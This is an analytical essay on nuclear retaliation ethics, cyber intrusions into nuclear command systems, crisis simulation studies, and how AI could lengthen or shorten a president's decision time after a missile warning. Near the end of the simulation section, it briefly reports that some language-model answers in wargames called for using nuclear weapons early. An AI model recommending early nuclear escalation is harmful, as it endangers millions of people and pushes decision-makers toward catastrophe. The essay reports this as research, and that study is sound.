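Retaliation might also end the war on better terms, by showing Moscow that continuing would do it more harm than stopping. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, allowed that limited strikes on remote military bases might be morally acceptable if they could reasonably be expected to bring a favourable settlement. But a president with several submarines at sea already has leverage, and could offer a ceasefire while keeping every missile in reserve. Moscow might, however, take his restraint as a sign that his orders weren't getting through.

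Another argument for retaliating is that destroying the attacker's remaining forces and industry might spare other countries from his domination after the war. Kavka took this seriously, but thought it could not outweigh the deaths of millions of innocent people and the damage to everyone's recovery. The argument would be stronger if the attacker were clearly planning further conquest or genocide.

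Punishment is a weaker reason to retaliate than it seems, because the people who ordered the attack would probably be in deep bunkers, while many of those killed would be children. Reputation is a reason to retaliate only if there could be future conflicts. It would matter little after an exchange that destroyed both countries, because hardly anyone would be left to influence. After a single nuclear strike on an airbase, however, other governments would watch closely to see whether the attacker had gained from using nuclear weapons, and a failure to respond might encourage them to do the same. The response wouldn't have to be nuclear.

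### Revenge

A leader who wants revenge for its own sake faces none of these difficulties, because retaliation gives him something he wants. MacIntosh concluded that this resolves the puzzle, because if having different preferences would prevent the attack, it is rational to acquire them and then to act on them. Lewis's answer to such arguments was that a desire someone implants in himself to deter an attack may clash with everything else he cares about, and acting on it is then rational only in a very limited sense.

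Most people already have the desire to retaliate. In an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, players could pay to take money from others who had not contributed to a shared fund. Nobody met the same partners again, so punishers could not benefit later. More than four in five players still punished someone at least once. In 2017 the political scientists Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argued that this common desire for revenge explains why threats of nuclear retaliation are believable even when carrying them out would be pointless.

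The experiments give much stronger evidence that people want revenge than that a president would retaliate. The players lost small sums and punished the people who had cheated them. A president would have lost cities, which should make him far angrier, but he would be killing people who had mostly done nothing to him. Revenge may also feel worse than people expect. When Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert ran a similar game in 2008, people expected to feel better after punishing a cheat, but those who punished felt worse than those who had no chance to.

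Lewis did not despise vengefulness, which he thought inseparable from loving one's country. He objected that nuclear vengeance would fall mostly on the wrong people, subjects of a dictatorship that they obeyed out of fear. By the same reasoning, he noted, Soviet crews preparing to retaliate against Americans might have had a better excuse than American crews, because citizens of a democracy share some responsibility for what their government does.

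### The threat that leaves something to chance

Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attacker. If Moscow values a successful attack at 10 and nuclear retaliation at −100, it should hold back when it thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 9 percent. Anger, patriotism and confusion alone probably make retaliation at least that likely.

Lesser provocations are harder to deter, because nobody believes that a president would start a nuclear war over a damaged satellite. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war instead of war itself. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Its essential feature is that the threatener does not fully control the final decision. A government that raises its alert level or sends ships close to the enemy's does not choose war, but each step makes it more likely that an accident or a frightened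 officer will start one.

Suppose Russia is jamming an American warning satellite, and the jamming is worth 5 to Moscow and −10 to Washington. Nuclear war would be worth −100 to each. Washington responds with an alert that creates a 7 percent chance of war if the jamming continues, which is an expected loss of 7 for each side. Russia should then stop, because it gains only 5 from the jamming. Moscow can believe that Washington will run the risk, since Washington would lose 10 by accepting the jamming.

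The method works only because the danger is real, and ten such confrontations would give about a 52 percent chance of at least one nuclear war. Both sides can also use it, so Moscow could answer with its own alert, and the risks would grow until one side gave way. A compromised command system adds to the danger because neither government can tell how much risk it is creating.

Schelling made the related argument that a leader may deter better if others think he is not fully rational or in control. In *Double Deterrence*, Zagare (2023) objects that a theory is inconsistent if it assumes states are rational but needs them to retaliate irrationally, and that its users can derive almost any policy from it. This objection is fair against theories that assume perfectly rational leaders on both sides, but weaker against the claim that real leaders might retaliate out of anger or lose control of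 events, and that their enemies know this.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain maintains this uncertainty through letters that prime ministers write to the captains of its four missile submarines. According to Forces News, the letters are identical, handwritten and kept in a safe inside another safe. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who helped to manage the British system, explains in *United Kingdom* that the letters deter because only the sitting prime minister knows what they contain, so an attacker can never rule out that they order retaliation.

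The government has not published the options. According to Pashby (2026), the Guardian reported in 2016 that they were said to include:

- Put yourself under American command, if the United States still exists.
- Go to Australia.
- Retaliate.
- Use your own judgement.

The Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* gives a slightly different list, which includes a plain order not to fire and handing the submarine to an unnamed ally. Pashby's newsletter asked the Ministry of Defence about the options in July 2026, when Andy Burnham had just replaced Keir Starmer, and the ministry replied that it held no information on them. In 2015 it had confirmed that the letters exist and that it does not keep old ones once a new prime minister has replaced them. James Callaghan, who held office from 1976 to 1979, is the only former prime minister to have said what he favoured. He said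 he would have retaliated, as a last resort and with great regret.

A prime minister can avoid Kavka's paradox because the letter is secret. Kavka's defender must really intend to retaliate because others would detect a bluff, but nobody can detect a bluff in a sealed letter. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be wrong can order the submarines not to fire without weakening deterrence, as long as he tells nobody. This doesn't work for a politician whose views are well known. Jeremy Corbyn, who led the Labour Party from 2015 to 2020, had said publicly that he would not use nuclear weapons, so a letter from him would have been a weaker deterrent.

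The instruction "Use your own judgement" would leave a submarine captain to decide whether retaliation served any purpose, with less information than a surviving government would have and no way to negotiate.

### What a compromise adds

A British submarine on patrol stays silent because transmitting could give away its position. If messages from home stop, the captain therefore cannot call to ask why. London might have been destroyed, or hackers might have disrupted the network. Gower writes that a captain must complete a long and complex process before opening the prime minister's letter, and this is the main protection against mistaking a hack for the destruction of London. British submarines lack the coded locks used on American ones, so a captain who made that mistake would not need a code from home to fire.

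The prime minister wrote the letter long before the attack, so the captain cannot learn from it who attacked. An American president might not know either. A few missiles fired from a submarine could be hard to trace, and the state that blinded American satellites might not be the one that launched the missiles. Lewis argued that a leader's ignorance leaves open the possibility that retaliation would do some good. Not knowing who attacked weakens his argument, because retaliating against the wrong country would start a second war and leave the real attacker unharmed.

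It is usually best to keep the surviving submarines waiting while investigators examine the debris and the missile tracks. British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire anyway. Delay is risky if the attacker still has weapons to use, or if the remaining communication channels are about to fail. A limited counterattack also needs better communications than an all-out one, because the president may have to change the targets or stop the strike if Moscow offers a ceasefire.

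Even if the order arrives, the crews have to believe it is genuine. Lewis thought they would be right to obey, since their orders would come from someone with the same aims and better information. Crews who know that intruders have been in the network have reason to doubt that their orders still come from such a person. Once the attack was over, Moscow would no longer need to hide its access, so it could tell every American crew about the intrusion and claim that their orders were forged. Two-person checks and sealed codes would help if the crews still trusted the codes.

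These doubts weaken deterrence less than one might expect. Suppose Moscow thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the president would choose to retaliate, and a 90 percent chance that the crews would obey the order if it reached them. Retaliation would then be 72 percent likely if the order got through. To bring the overall chance below 9 percent, the intruders would need about an 88 percent chance of blocking the order on every channel.

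### Nuclear threats against attacks that are not nuclear

An attack on NC3 need not involve a nuclear weapon or kill anyone. The 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems. The 2022 review dropped these examples. It said the fundamental role of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but that they also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". An attack that disabled American nuclear command could presumably still qualify.

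Russia's doctrine of November 2024 is more specific and lists conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is enemy action against critical state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. The Russian word for "action" is broader than "attack", so it could cover a cyber operation. The 2020 version had a similar condition. The 2024 doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which seems aimed at Ukraine and its Western backers.

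One reason to believe these threats is that so much is at stake. A state that cannot send launch orders has lost its protection against nuclear attack, and it may reasonably take the damage for the start of one. Its rival cannot be sure that the state would stay calm. A vague threat may be enough to deter the rival, because disabling a radar or a satellite is not worth even a small chance of nuclear war. Removing the threat altogether might suggest that such attacks are acceptable as long as nobody uses a nuclear weapon.

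The case against retaliating is that it would do far more harm than the original attack. A president who answered a cyberattack with nuclear weapons would almost guarantee the nuclear war that his command system exists to prevent, possibly against the wrong country. As with a first strike, he may also be unable to carry out the threat if the attack has blocked launch orders. If it hasn't, he still has his deterrent and much less reason to use it. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine hit its radars and bombers, which also supports restraint, although Ukraine could not have followed up with a nuclear strike.

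How believable the threat of a nuclear response is depends mostly on what the attacker does. A state that destroyed several warning satellites during a war, while its own missile forces were preparing to fire, would seriously risk a nuclear response. The threat would not be believable against malware that copied files, even from a launch network. The European case falls between these two. A nuclear response there would be a first strike and, by Ellsberg's reasoning, would make sense only if a Russian attack was very likely.

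Governments could make the threat more believable by limiting the response they promise. Washington could say that it would answer a destructive Russian attack on its nuclear command with conventional or cyber strikes on the forces responsible, without saying whether it would go further. Entanglement would still be a danger, since a conventional strike could hit systems that Russia's nuclear and conventional forces share.

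## What do people choose in simulated crises?

No public record exists of a leader having to decide during a crisis what to do about intruders in a nuclear command system, so researchers study the choice by simulating crises with recruited players. Two simulations come closest to the president's position in the European case, and at first sight their results conflict. Few teams used nuclear weapons in a wargame about hacked command systems, but most people launched in a virtual-reality study where each participant plays a president facing a missile warning.

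### Our State and Other State

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams. They used it to test three predictions. The first was that fear would make teams with a vulnerable command system the quickest to use nuclear weapons. The second was that uncertainty would make those teams cautious, so they would hold back. The third was that the danger would come from teams that had an exploit and trusted it too much.

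Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State" and shared out roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. The neighbouring "Other State" was its equal in nuclear forces, conventional strength and wealth. The game had two scenarios:

- **The uprising:** Other State stirs up a revolt in Gray Region, a part of Our State where many of Other State's ethnic kin live. It sends in security forces, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, "including the nuclear option".
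- **The invasion:** Other State has invaded and is mobilising its nuclear forces. The organisers told players that it was considering using them pre-emptively.

The organisers assigned teams at random to one of four conditions: an exploit in Other State's NC3, a vulnerability in their own, both, or neither. Teams with an exploit read that it had "a high probability of success" and "cuts off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks", though nobody knew for how long. Teams with a vulnerability read that, according to intelligence, Other State had the same kind of access to their system, and that it was "unclear how to mitigate" the problem.

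The researchers made both the exploit and the vulnerability far more powerful than they thought likely in reality. If even an exploit this strong had made no difference to the players, a weaker one would be unlikely to matter. The president in the European crisis most resembles the teams that had only the vulnerability, but if his own hackers have got into Russian command, he resembles the teams that had both.

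Each team wrote a plan, choosing from a list of sixteen kinds of action. The players then individually answered survey questions about their reasons. The two scenarios took about three hours in total. Nobody played Other State, and the invasion scenario began the same way regardless of how a team had responded to the uprising.

### Who used nuclear weapons

In the uprising scenario, teams mostly chose diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. A third put their nuclear forces on alert, but none used them. In the invasion scenario, 85 percent planned air attacks and 81 percent planned a nuclear alert, but only nine of the 97 teams (9 percent) used nuclear weapons. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use them.

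| What the team had | Nuclear alert (uprising) | Used exploit (uprising) | Used exploit (invasion) | Used nuclear weapons (invasion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the rate above | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

The percentages for nuclear use fit five of the 23 teams with only an exploit and three of the 26 with both, which leaves one of the nine teams that used nuclear weapons unaccounted for. About half of all the teams had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all eight of these teams would have one is about 0.5^8, or 0.4 percent. The link between exploits and nuclear use is therefore probably real, although the evidence comes from only a few teams.

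The difference between 21 and 11 percent is much less reliable. Even if vulnerability had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The game therefore doesn't show that exploit owners became less likely to go nuclear because they were vulnerable themselves.

### Why vulnerable teams held back

Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 percent said during the uprising that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so during the invasion. No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of "use it or lose it", in which a leader fires as soon as he learns his system is vulnerable.

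Some players said they doubted their weapons would work. One wrote, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". The same doubt weakens the case for pre-emption.

Schneider suggested a different reason in an interview with The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Her hunch was that cyberattacks feel less real than bombs, and that having to work out what happened and whether it was deliberate gives people the emotional distance to think. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast, she said that uncertainty about cyber operations made her players confused and anxious but slowed them down.

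If cyberattacks simply feel remote, the president in the European crisis would probably stay calm too. But if players held back because they doubted their weapons would work, they might stop holding back once they learned that an order would get through today but not tomorrow. The game did not distinguish between these explanations, because players did not know whether Other State had already activated its exploit.

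### Confidence in the exploit

The first danger Schneider and colleagues identify from the game is overconfidence. Most teams that had an exploit used it once the invasion began. During the uprising, some teams held back because they were vulnerable themselves, but by the invasion this no longer stopped them. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability reasoned that it had to assume its own system was compromised, so it would attack Other State's "to buy time in preventing nuclear attack".

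Players also treated the exploit as part of a larger attack. In the invasion scenario, 43 teams described counterforce plans: 20 relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, and only four planned such attacks without it. One exploit-only team planned to hack Other State's NC3, bomb its nuclear weapons with conventional forces, and then retake the lost land and force a surrender. This fits the cyber commitment problem, since an exploit that may soon stop working gives its owner a reason to attack while it still works.

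Many players considered the cyberattack mild because it was covert and harder to trace than other attacks. Their opponent would probably have disagreed, since a government whose launch orders stop getting through during an invasion has good reason to expect an attack on its nuclear weapons. Many of these teams were planning such an attack.

It is less clear whether this counts as overconfidence, because the organisers had told exploit owners that success was highly probable. Players who relied on the exploit were believing their briefing. Vulnerable players had weaker evidence, an intelligence report about what Other State thought its exploit could do, and they could reasonably doubt both the report and Other State's judgement. Some of the difference in how players treated exploits and vulnerabilities may therefore come from the wording of the briefings, which the researchers want future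 games to vary.

Teams that had no exploit provide better evidence. A little over 30 percent of them included one in their invasion plans, often as a central part, although nobody had told them that such a weapon existed or would work. One control team proposed to "deter nuclear attack by cyber attack on nuclear C3".

An exploit would be dangerous even if its owner were right to be confident in it, because it would make the owner more willing to strike first. An overconfident owner might also strike and suffer retaliation anyway.

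### Giving up control

Vulnerable teams posed the other danger. They were reluctant to fire, but some tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating launch authority in advance or automating it. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", meaning orders to retaliate even if the leadership was dead. Schneider and colleagues say that many teams turned to such measures but give no count, so the game shows that people will consider them under pressure, but not how often.

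Some plans to delegate authority were alarmingly loose. During the uprising, a team with both an exploit and a vulnerability proposed telling Other State that lower-level commanders could retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a "successful attack on our NC3", and giving them that authority. A team with only a vulnerability wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to launch if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

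The first of these plans is flawed because a commander could mistake a malfunction for an attack on NC3 and launch. A real attack is also a risk. If Other State behaved like the exploit owners in the game, it would probably use its exploit against NC3 after an invasion, perhaps believing this was the mild option, and so meet the commander's condition for nuclear retaliation.

Teams hoped that announcing such arrangements would deter Other State from using its exploit. This is reasonable if Other State believes the announcement and is sure it can avoid triggering a launch by accident. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) used a survey to examine how credible automated threats are.

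The exploit's popularity also makes a ban on attacks on NC3 look less achievable. Schneider and colleagues think states will want such exploits and that a norm against using them may be hard to establish. They recommend building more resilient command networks.

### How far to trust the wargame

Nobody played Other State, so the game ended before the consequences of a plan could appear. *Wargames as Data* (2023) criticises the game for this and for using fictional countries. It describes a trilemma in which designers have to trade off analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play, and says that this game favours analysis. That choice let the researchers compare the four conditions, because every team faced the same problem.

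The lack of an opponent matters most for the finding about vulnerability. Players learned that Other State could cut off their launch orders, but nobody ever did. The president in the European crisis also starts out knowing that his orders could be cut off. If a message to the submarines then went unanswered, he would be in a situation that no team had to face.

Only 15 percent of players called themselves cyber experts and 16 percent nuclear experts. This mix matters less because specialists play the crisis much like everyone else and differ mainly in the details, such as knowing how to use reserve forces for cyber defence, Schneider told The Record. Experts were not obviously more restrained, either. In the invasion scenario, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the other 49. These numbers are too small to show that experts make nuclear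 use more likely.

The equal balance of forces is a more serious limit. Our State had a large nuclear arsenal on several kinds of launcher, so its players had some reason to expect that part of it would survive an attack. A leader with a dozen exposed missiles might react very differently to the same vulnerability. When asked how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans, at least 40 percent of players said they would have done more in cyberspace, but they were guessing about a game they hadn't played.

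The players faced no real consequences, which could have skewed the results in either direction. They could order a nuclear strike without killing anyone, which may have made them more reckless than real leaders. They also weren't frightened for their families, which may have made them calmer. The 9 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the probability of nuclear use in a real invasion. The comparison between teams with and without an exploit is more trustworthy because both played under the same artificial conditions.

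### Twelve minutes as president

Unlike the wargame, which gave players time to talk, the other simulation, Nuclear Biscuit, gives participants about fifteen minutes, and the president decides alone. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt developed it and named it after the card that carries the president's launch codes. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*, Weiner planned the study to examine crises involving land-based missiles. Critics have long argued that the vulnerability of these missiles encourages launch on warning.

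In the Guardian article *‘15 minutes to save the world’*, Borger (2021) described his turn in a simulated nuclear crisis. He put on goggles and found himself in the Oval Office. A siren went off, and an officer took him down to a bunker. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos, and that about 2 million Americans would die. He had less than thirteen minutes left to decide, and a general warned him that the country would lose all its land-based missiles if he took longer.

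A military aide then laid out three options:

| Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|
| Missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| A full-scale counterforce attack | 10–25 million |
| The above, with war industries and the leadership added | 30–45 million |

None of the three options was to hold fire. Borger asked whether the warning could be the result of a cyberattack, and his aides said nobody could be sure. His national security adviser remembered a recent report of an attempt to hack the early-warning network. Borger rejected all three options. He waited until missiles had landed and his staff had confirmed the attack was real before ordering a strike on Russia's remaining weapons.

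Few participants did the same. Kütt told Borger that most had chosen an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles says that two-thirds launch, even when they hear that the alarm may be false. These accounts don't fit together well, since a third of participants is more than "very few". Kütt was speaking while the study was still under way, which may explain part of the difference. Kütt and Riles may also have counted delayed orders like Borger's differently.

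Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says that Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, but its project description doesn't give the number of participants. In a later seminar announcement, the program describes one experiment and two controlled observations, and says the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a research archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025). Without the group sizes and the results for each version, the two-thirds figure is only a rough guide.

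According to Borger, the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision. A new president may have more political experience than a student but no more practice for a nuclear attack, which weakens the usual objection that students are not presidents.

Launching is also harder to defend than the general's warning suggests. If the participant waits until the clock runs out, the United States loses its silo-based missiles but keeps its submarines. Weiner thinks people under pressure fall back on habits and language that put military assets ahead of human lives. A participant could argue that a prompt strike might destroy Russian missiles that would otherwise hit American cities, but someone who is 90 percent sure the warning is real also accepts a 10 percent chance of killing at least 5 million people and starting a nuclear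 war over a false alarm.

### The list of options

Weiner told Borger that some participants seemed to choose an option "just because they want to be over". She later tested whether the list of options itself affected people's choices. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports on a survey experiment in which some people were given an explicit option not to launch, while others saw only a choice of nuclear strikes. More people declined to launch when that option was listed. Many of these additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They apparently wanted to refuse but didn't think of it unless the option was listed.

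A related survey used a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American troops. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the original version in 2017. About 56 percent of Americans approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 48 percent approved of one that would kill 2 million. The psychologist Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and their colleagues later let people choose the smaller strike, the larger strike or no attack. More people then chose the smaller strike because it looked moderate next to the larger one.

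These surveys polled members of the public, who have no part in the decision, and the war with Iran involves neither a missile warning nor a hacked command system. The results still suggest that officers who prepare a president's options could make nuclear use more likely without recommending it. Weiner wants every presentation to give the option of not launching the same visual and spoken emphasis as the strikes. This would take little effort, and her experiment contradicts the main objection, that a president already knows he can refuse.

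### Why the simulations differ

The wargame and Nuclear Biscuit differ in several ways. In Nuclear Biscuit, sensors report that missiles are already in the air, the participant has minutes to decide instead of an hour or more, nobody can overrule him, and his list of options contains only strikes. In the wargame, the enemy was threatening to use nuclear weapons but had not launched any, and most of the sixteen actions were not nuclear. Any of these differences could explain why the wargame's players mostly held back and Nuclear Biscuit's participants mostly launched, but only the effect of the list has been tested separately.

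Researchers can make better comparisons by studying the same question in different ways. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum used both a wargame and a survey experiment to test whether specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Researchers could likewise give a scenario about a hacked command system to a team with an hour to decide, and then to one person with twelve minutes. Such coordinated work is still unusual. In *People’s Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 articles on the subject since the end of the Cold War, but little sign that one-off studies were forming a coherent field.

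The president in the European crisis could face both situations in turn. After the intrusion report, he has hours to consult his cabinet, as the wargame teams did, and the evidence suggests he would probably hold back. If a missile warning arrived that evening, he would have minutes and a list of strikes to choose from. It would make sense for him to use the earlier hours to decide whether he is willing to launch on warning at all, and to tell his staff to add waiting to the list.

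Neither simulation tested how people respond to AI. Schneider has since worked with a computer scientist on using language models in wargames, and she told The Record that although most of a model's answers may resemble human ones, some call for using nuclear weapons early. In her cyber game, players built war plans around an exploit after reading a few lines about it, and some did so without even those lines. A president might just as readily trust an AI program's report of a way to block Russian launch orders.

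## How does AI change the time for a decision?

In the European crisis, the time the president would have for a decision after a missile warning depends mainly on where the missiles come from and whether he wants the option to launch his own before they land. AI could give him more time by helping officers judge the warning sooner, or less by speeding up everything around him.

### From launch to impact

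Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine near the coast about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority, describes what would happen during that time. Satellites would detect the launch almost at once and send the data to the Pentagon, Strategic Command in Nebraska, and NORAD, the American–Canadian warning command in Colorado. Warning teams would then give their commanders a first judgement of how likely the attack is to be real. If the attack looked massive, officers would probably call the president immediately. Otherwise they would consult more and more senior people before calling him.

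Ground radars could identify missiles from Russia about ten minutes after launch. Until then the warning comes from infrared satellites alone, so it does not meet the rule that two different kinds of sensor should agree. The president could still order a launch without waiting for the radars.

Once the president has chosen an option and proved his identity, the Pentagon could send the order within about a minute. NTI puts the launch process at two minutes for missiles in silos and twelve for missiles on submarines, while Knight-Boyle gives about fifteen for submarines. The table shows roughly when each step would happen, assuming the president joins the call five minutes after the enemy launches.

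| Minutes after launch | Missiles from Russia | Missiles from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| President joins the call | 5 | 5 |
| Ground radars detect the missiles | About 10 | Depends on the launch point |
| Last moment to order a launch from silos | 27 | 12 |
| Impact | 30 | 15 |

In the first case, the president can use only part of the 22 minutes to decide. If moving him to a secure place takes four minutes, officers need five to explain the attack and his options, and they want four in reserve in case something goes wrong, he has nine left. This fits the estimate of some analysts, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that he would have less than ten. In the submarine case he has seven minutes in total, so a five-minute briefing would leave him two, even if nobody moved him and nothing went wrong.

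The president might also have to decide without some of his usual advisers, because officers may fail to reach them. During a crisis, Strategic Command can prepare a new strike option that uses only a few weapons, but lawyers still have to review it. There would be no time to plan a new strike with hundreds of weapons. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

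### What launch on warning requires

To be able to launch on warning, a state must keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, prepare strike plans in advance, and be able to reach its leader at any hour. The leader must also be willing to act on sensor readings before an explosion confirms them. SIPRI's 2025 paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* gives Russia and the United States as examples of states with this posture, and France as one without it. China and India typically store their warheads away from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to launch.

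The deadline exists mainly because an attack could destroy the silo missiles and communications. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back if the alarm is false, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.

Supporters of the option say it strengthens deterrence because an attacker cannot count on destroying the silo missiles. They add that the president can still wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous reading for an all-out attack. Critics answer that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information, which would expose a false alarm.

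The Institute for Defense Analyses studied this question on Congress's orders. For *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) interviewed current and former officials, and they advised keeping the ability to launch quickly. They thought the president was most likely to face time pressure after an enemy used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, when he would have hours or days to decide. He would have only minutes in the most extreme cases, such as an attack about to destroy American missiles or cut his links to them.

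Since the submarines would probably survive, launching on warning gains little compared with the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The argument for it is stronger if the president may lose contact with the submarines as well. The European crisis is unusually difficult because intruders who can block later orders give him a reason to launch on warning, but if they can also plant false data, he has a reason to distrust the warning.

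### Where AI could save minutes

AI can do little to speed up warning at the first step, because satellites already detect a launch almost immediately. It could save more time between detection and the point when the president believes the warning. During that time, officers have to compare readings, rule out faults, and explain the result to a president who may have been asleep. Hays argues that if AI made warning data clearer, more decision-makers could join the conference and talk for longer. Agahi's example is that AI might compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

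If AI gave officers as much confidence at minute five as they now have at minute ten, the president would gain five minutes, which could increase his thinking time by more than half. But AI cannot make a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon, so the extra confidence would have to come from infrared data, and the president would be acting on one kind of evidence instead of two. The United States is adding many more warning satellites, which could expose a fault in any one of them. Hays asks how officers should weigh data from such satellites when the data is lower in quality and the system lacks the strict certification required for nuclear command.

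AI could save far more time if it gave warning before a launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of enemy preparations, so that staff can start planning hours earlier. But AI may be least reliable at this task. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, such as calculating where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as what a foreign leader intends. AI is good at puzzles, but the reason for Russia's missile dispersal is a mystery. The meaning of the warning signs in Project RYaN was also a mystery, and faster processing would not have helped the KGB identify which ones mattered.

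AI might also make it easier to wait until after an attack to decide whether to launch. Hays suggests that it could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate quickly which forces had survived. A president who expected a reliable estimate within an hour of the explosions would have less reason to launch before them.

American commanders are optimistic about such uses. General Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". That could mean giving the president information sooner, which leaves him more time to think, or getting a decision from him sooner, which leaves him less. Scharre and Depp have argued since 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks. At a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and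 Communications* (2025), some participants welcomed using AI to lengthen the decision window, but others warned that fast analysis encourages quick decisions and could shorten it.

### How much does an alarm prove?

A sensor that is right 99 percent of the time can still give alarms that are nearly always false. Suppose that on a given occasion there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way. The sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks, but it also raises an alarm on 1 percent of the occasions when there is no attack. These numbers are invented, but any warning system faces the same problem.

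Over a million such occasions, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. On the other 999,900 occasions it would raise about 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of 10,098 alarms would be real, or about 1 percent. In general, if p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

Chance that the alarm is real = (p × d) / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

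| Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Which sensors raise the alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | One | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | One | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Two, independent | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Two, using the same corrupted data | 1% |
| 1 in 100 (crisis) | 1% | One | 50% |
| 1 in 100 (crisis) | 1% | Two, independent | 99% |

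If AI cut false alarms to a tenth, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would rise from 1 percent to 9 percent. A second independent sensor helps more. If both sensors raise the alarm, the chance of attack is about 50 percent, and if only the first does, it falls back to 1 in 10,000.

The second sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If half of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second, the chance of attack when both sound an alarm is only about 2 percent. Software that merges everything into one picture can create this problem. The satellite and the radar may be independent, but if the president sees both only through the same program, an error in that program affects both.

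The same alarm is rightly much more worrying in a crisis. If the chance of attack was 1 percent beforehand, alarms from two independent sensors raise it to 99 percent. Under the earlier invented values for a sound command system, the president should strike only above 92 percent, so this alarm would pass the threshold. But suppose he also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that someone has planted a false attack in both data streams. The chance of a real attack then falls to about 50 percent. If he knows that intruders are in his networks, he can hardly rule out such a deception.

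He could also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI program has already taken the crisis into account when it reports a 50 percent chance of attack. If he thinks the figure comes from the sensors alone, he may reason that the crisis makes an attack 100 times as likely as usual and adjust the odds accordingly. He would then be 99 percent sure of an attack when the evidence supports only a 50 percent chance. His staff therefore need to tell him what evidence the program has already included.

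### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Several command centres received the same false picture, so their agreement did not confirm an attack. Officers found the mistake by checking directly with the separate satellites and radars, which showed no attack. According to Hays, they held a threat assessment conference but did not move on to a missile attack conference, where they would have prepared a response.

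On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably misled the satellites.

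The same arithmetic applies to Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles. If 1 in 100 real attacks and half of all false alarms would show as few as five missiles, seeing only five divides the odds of a real attack by 50. An alarm that had an even chance of being real would then have only about a 2 percent chance.

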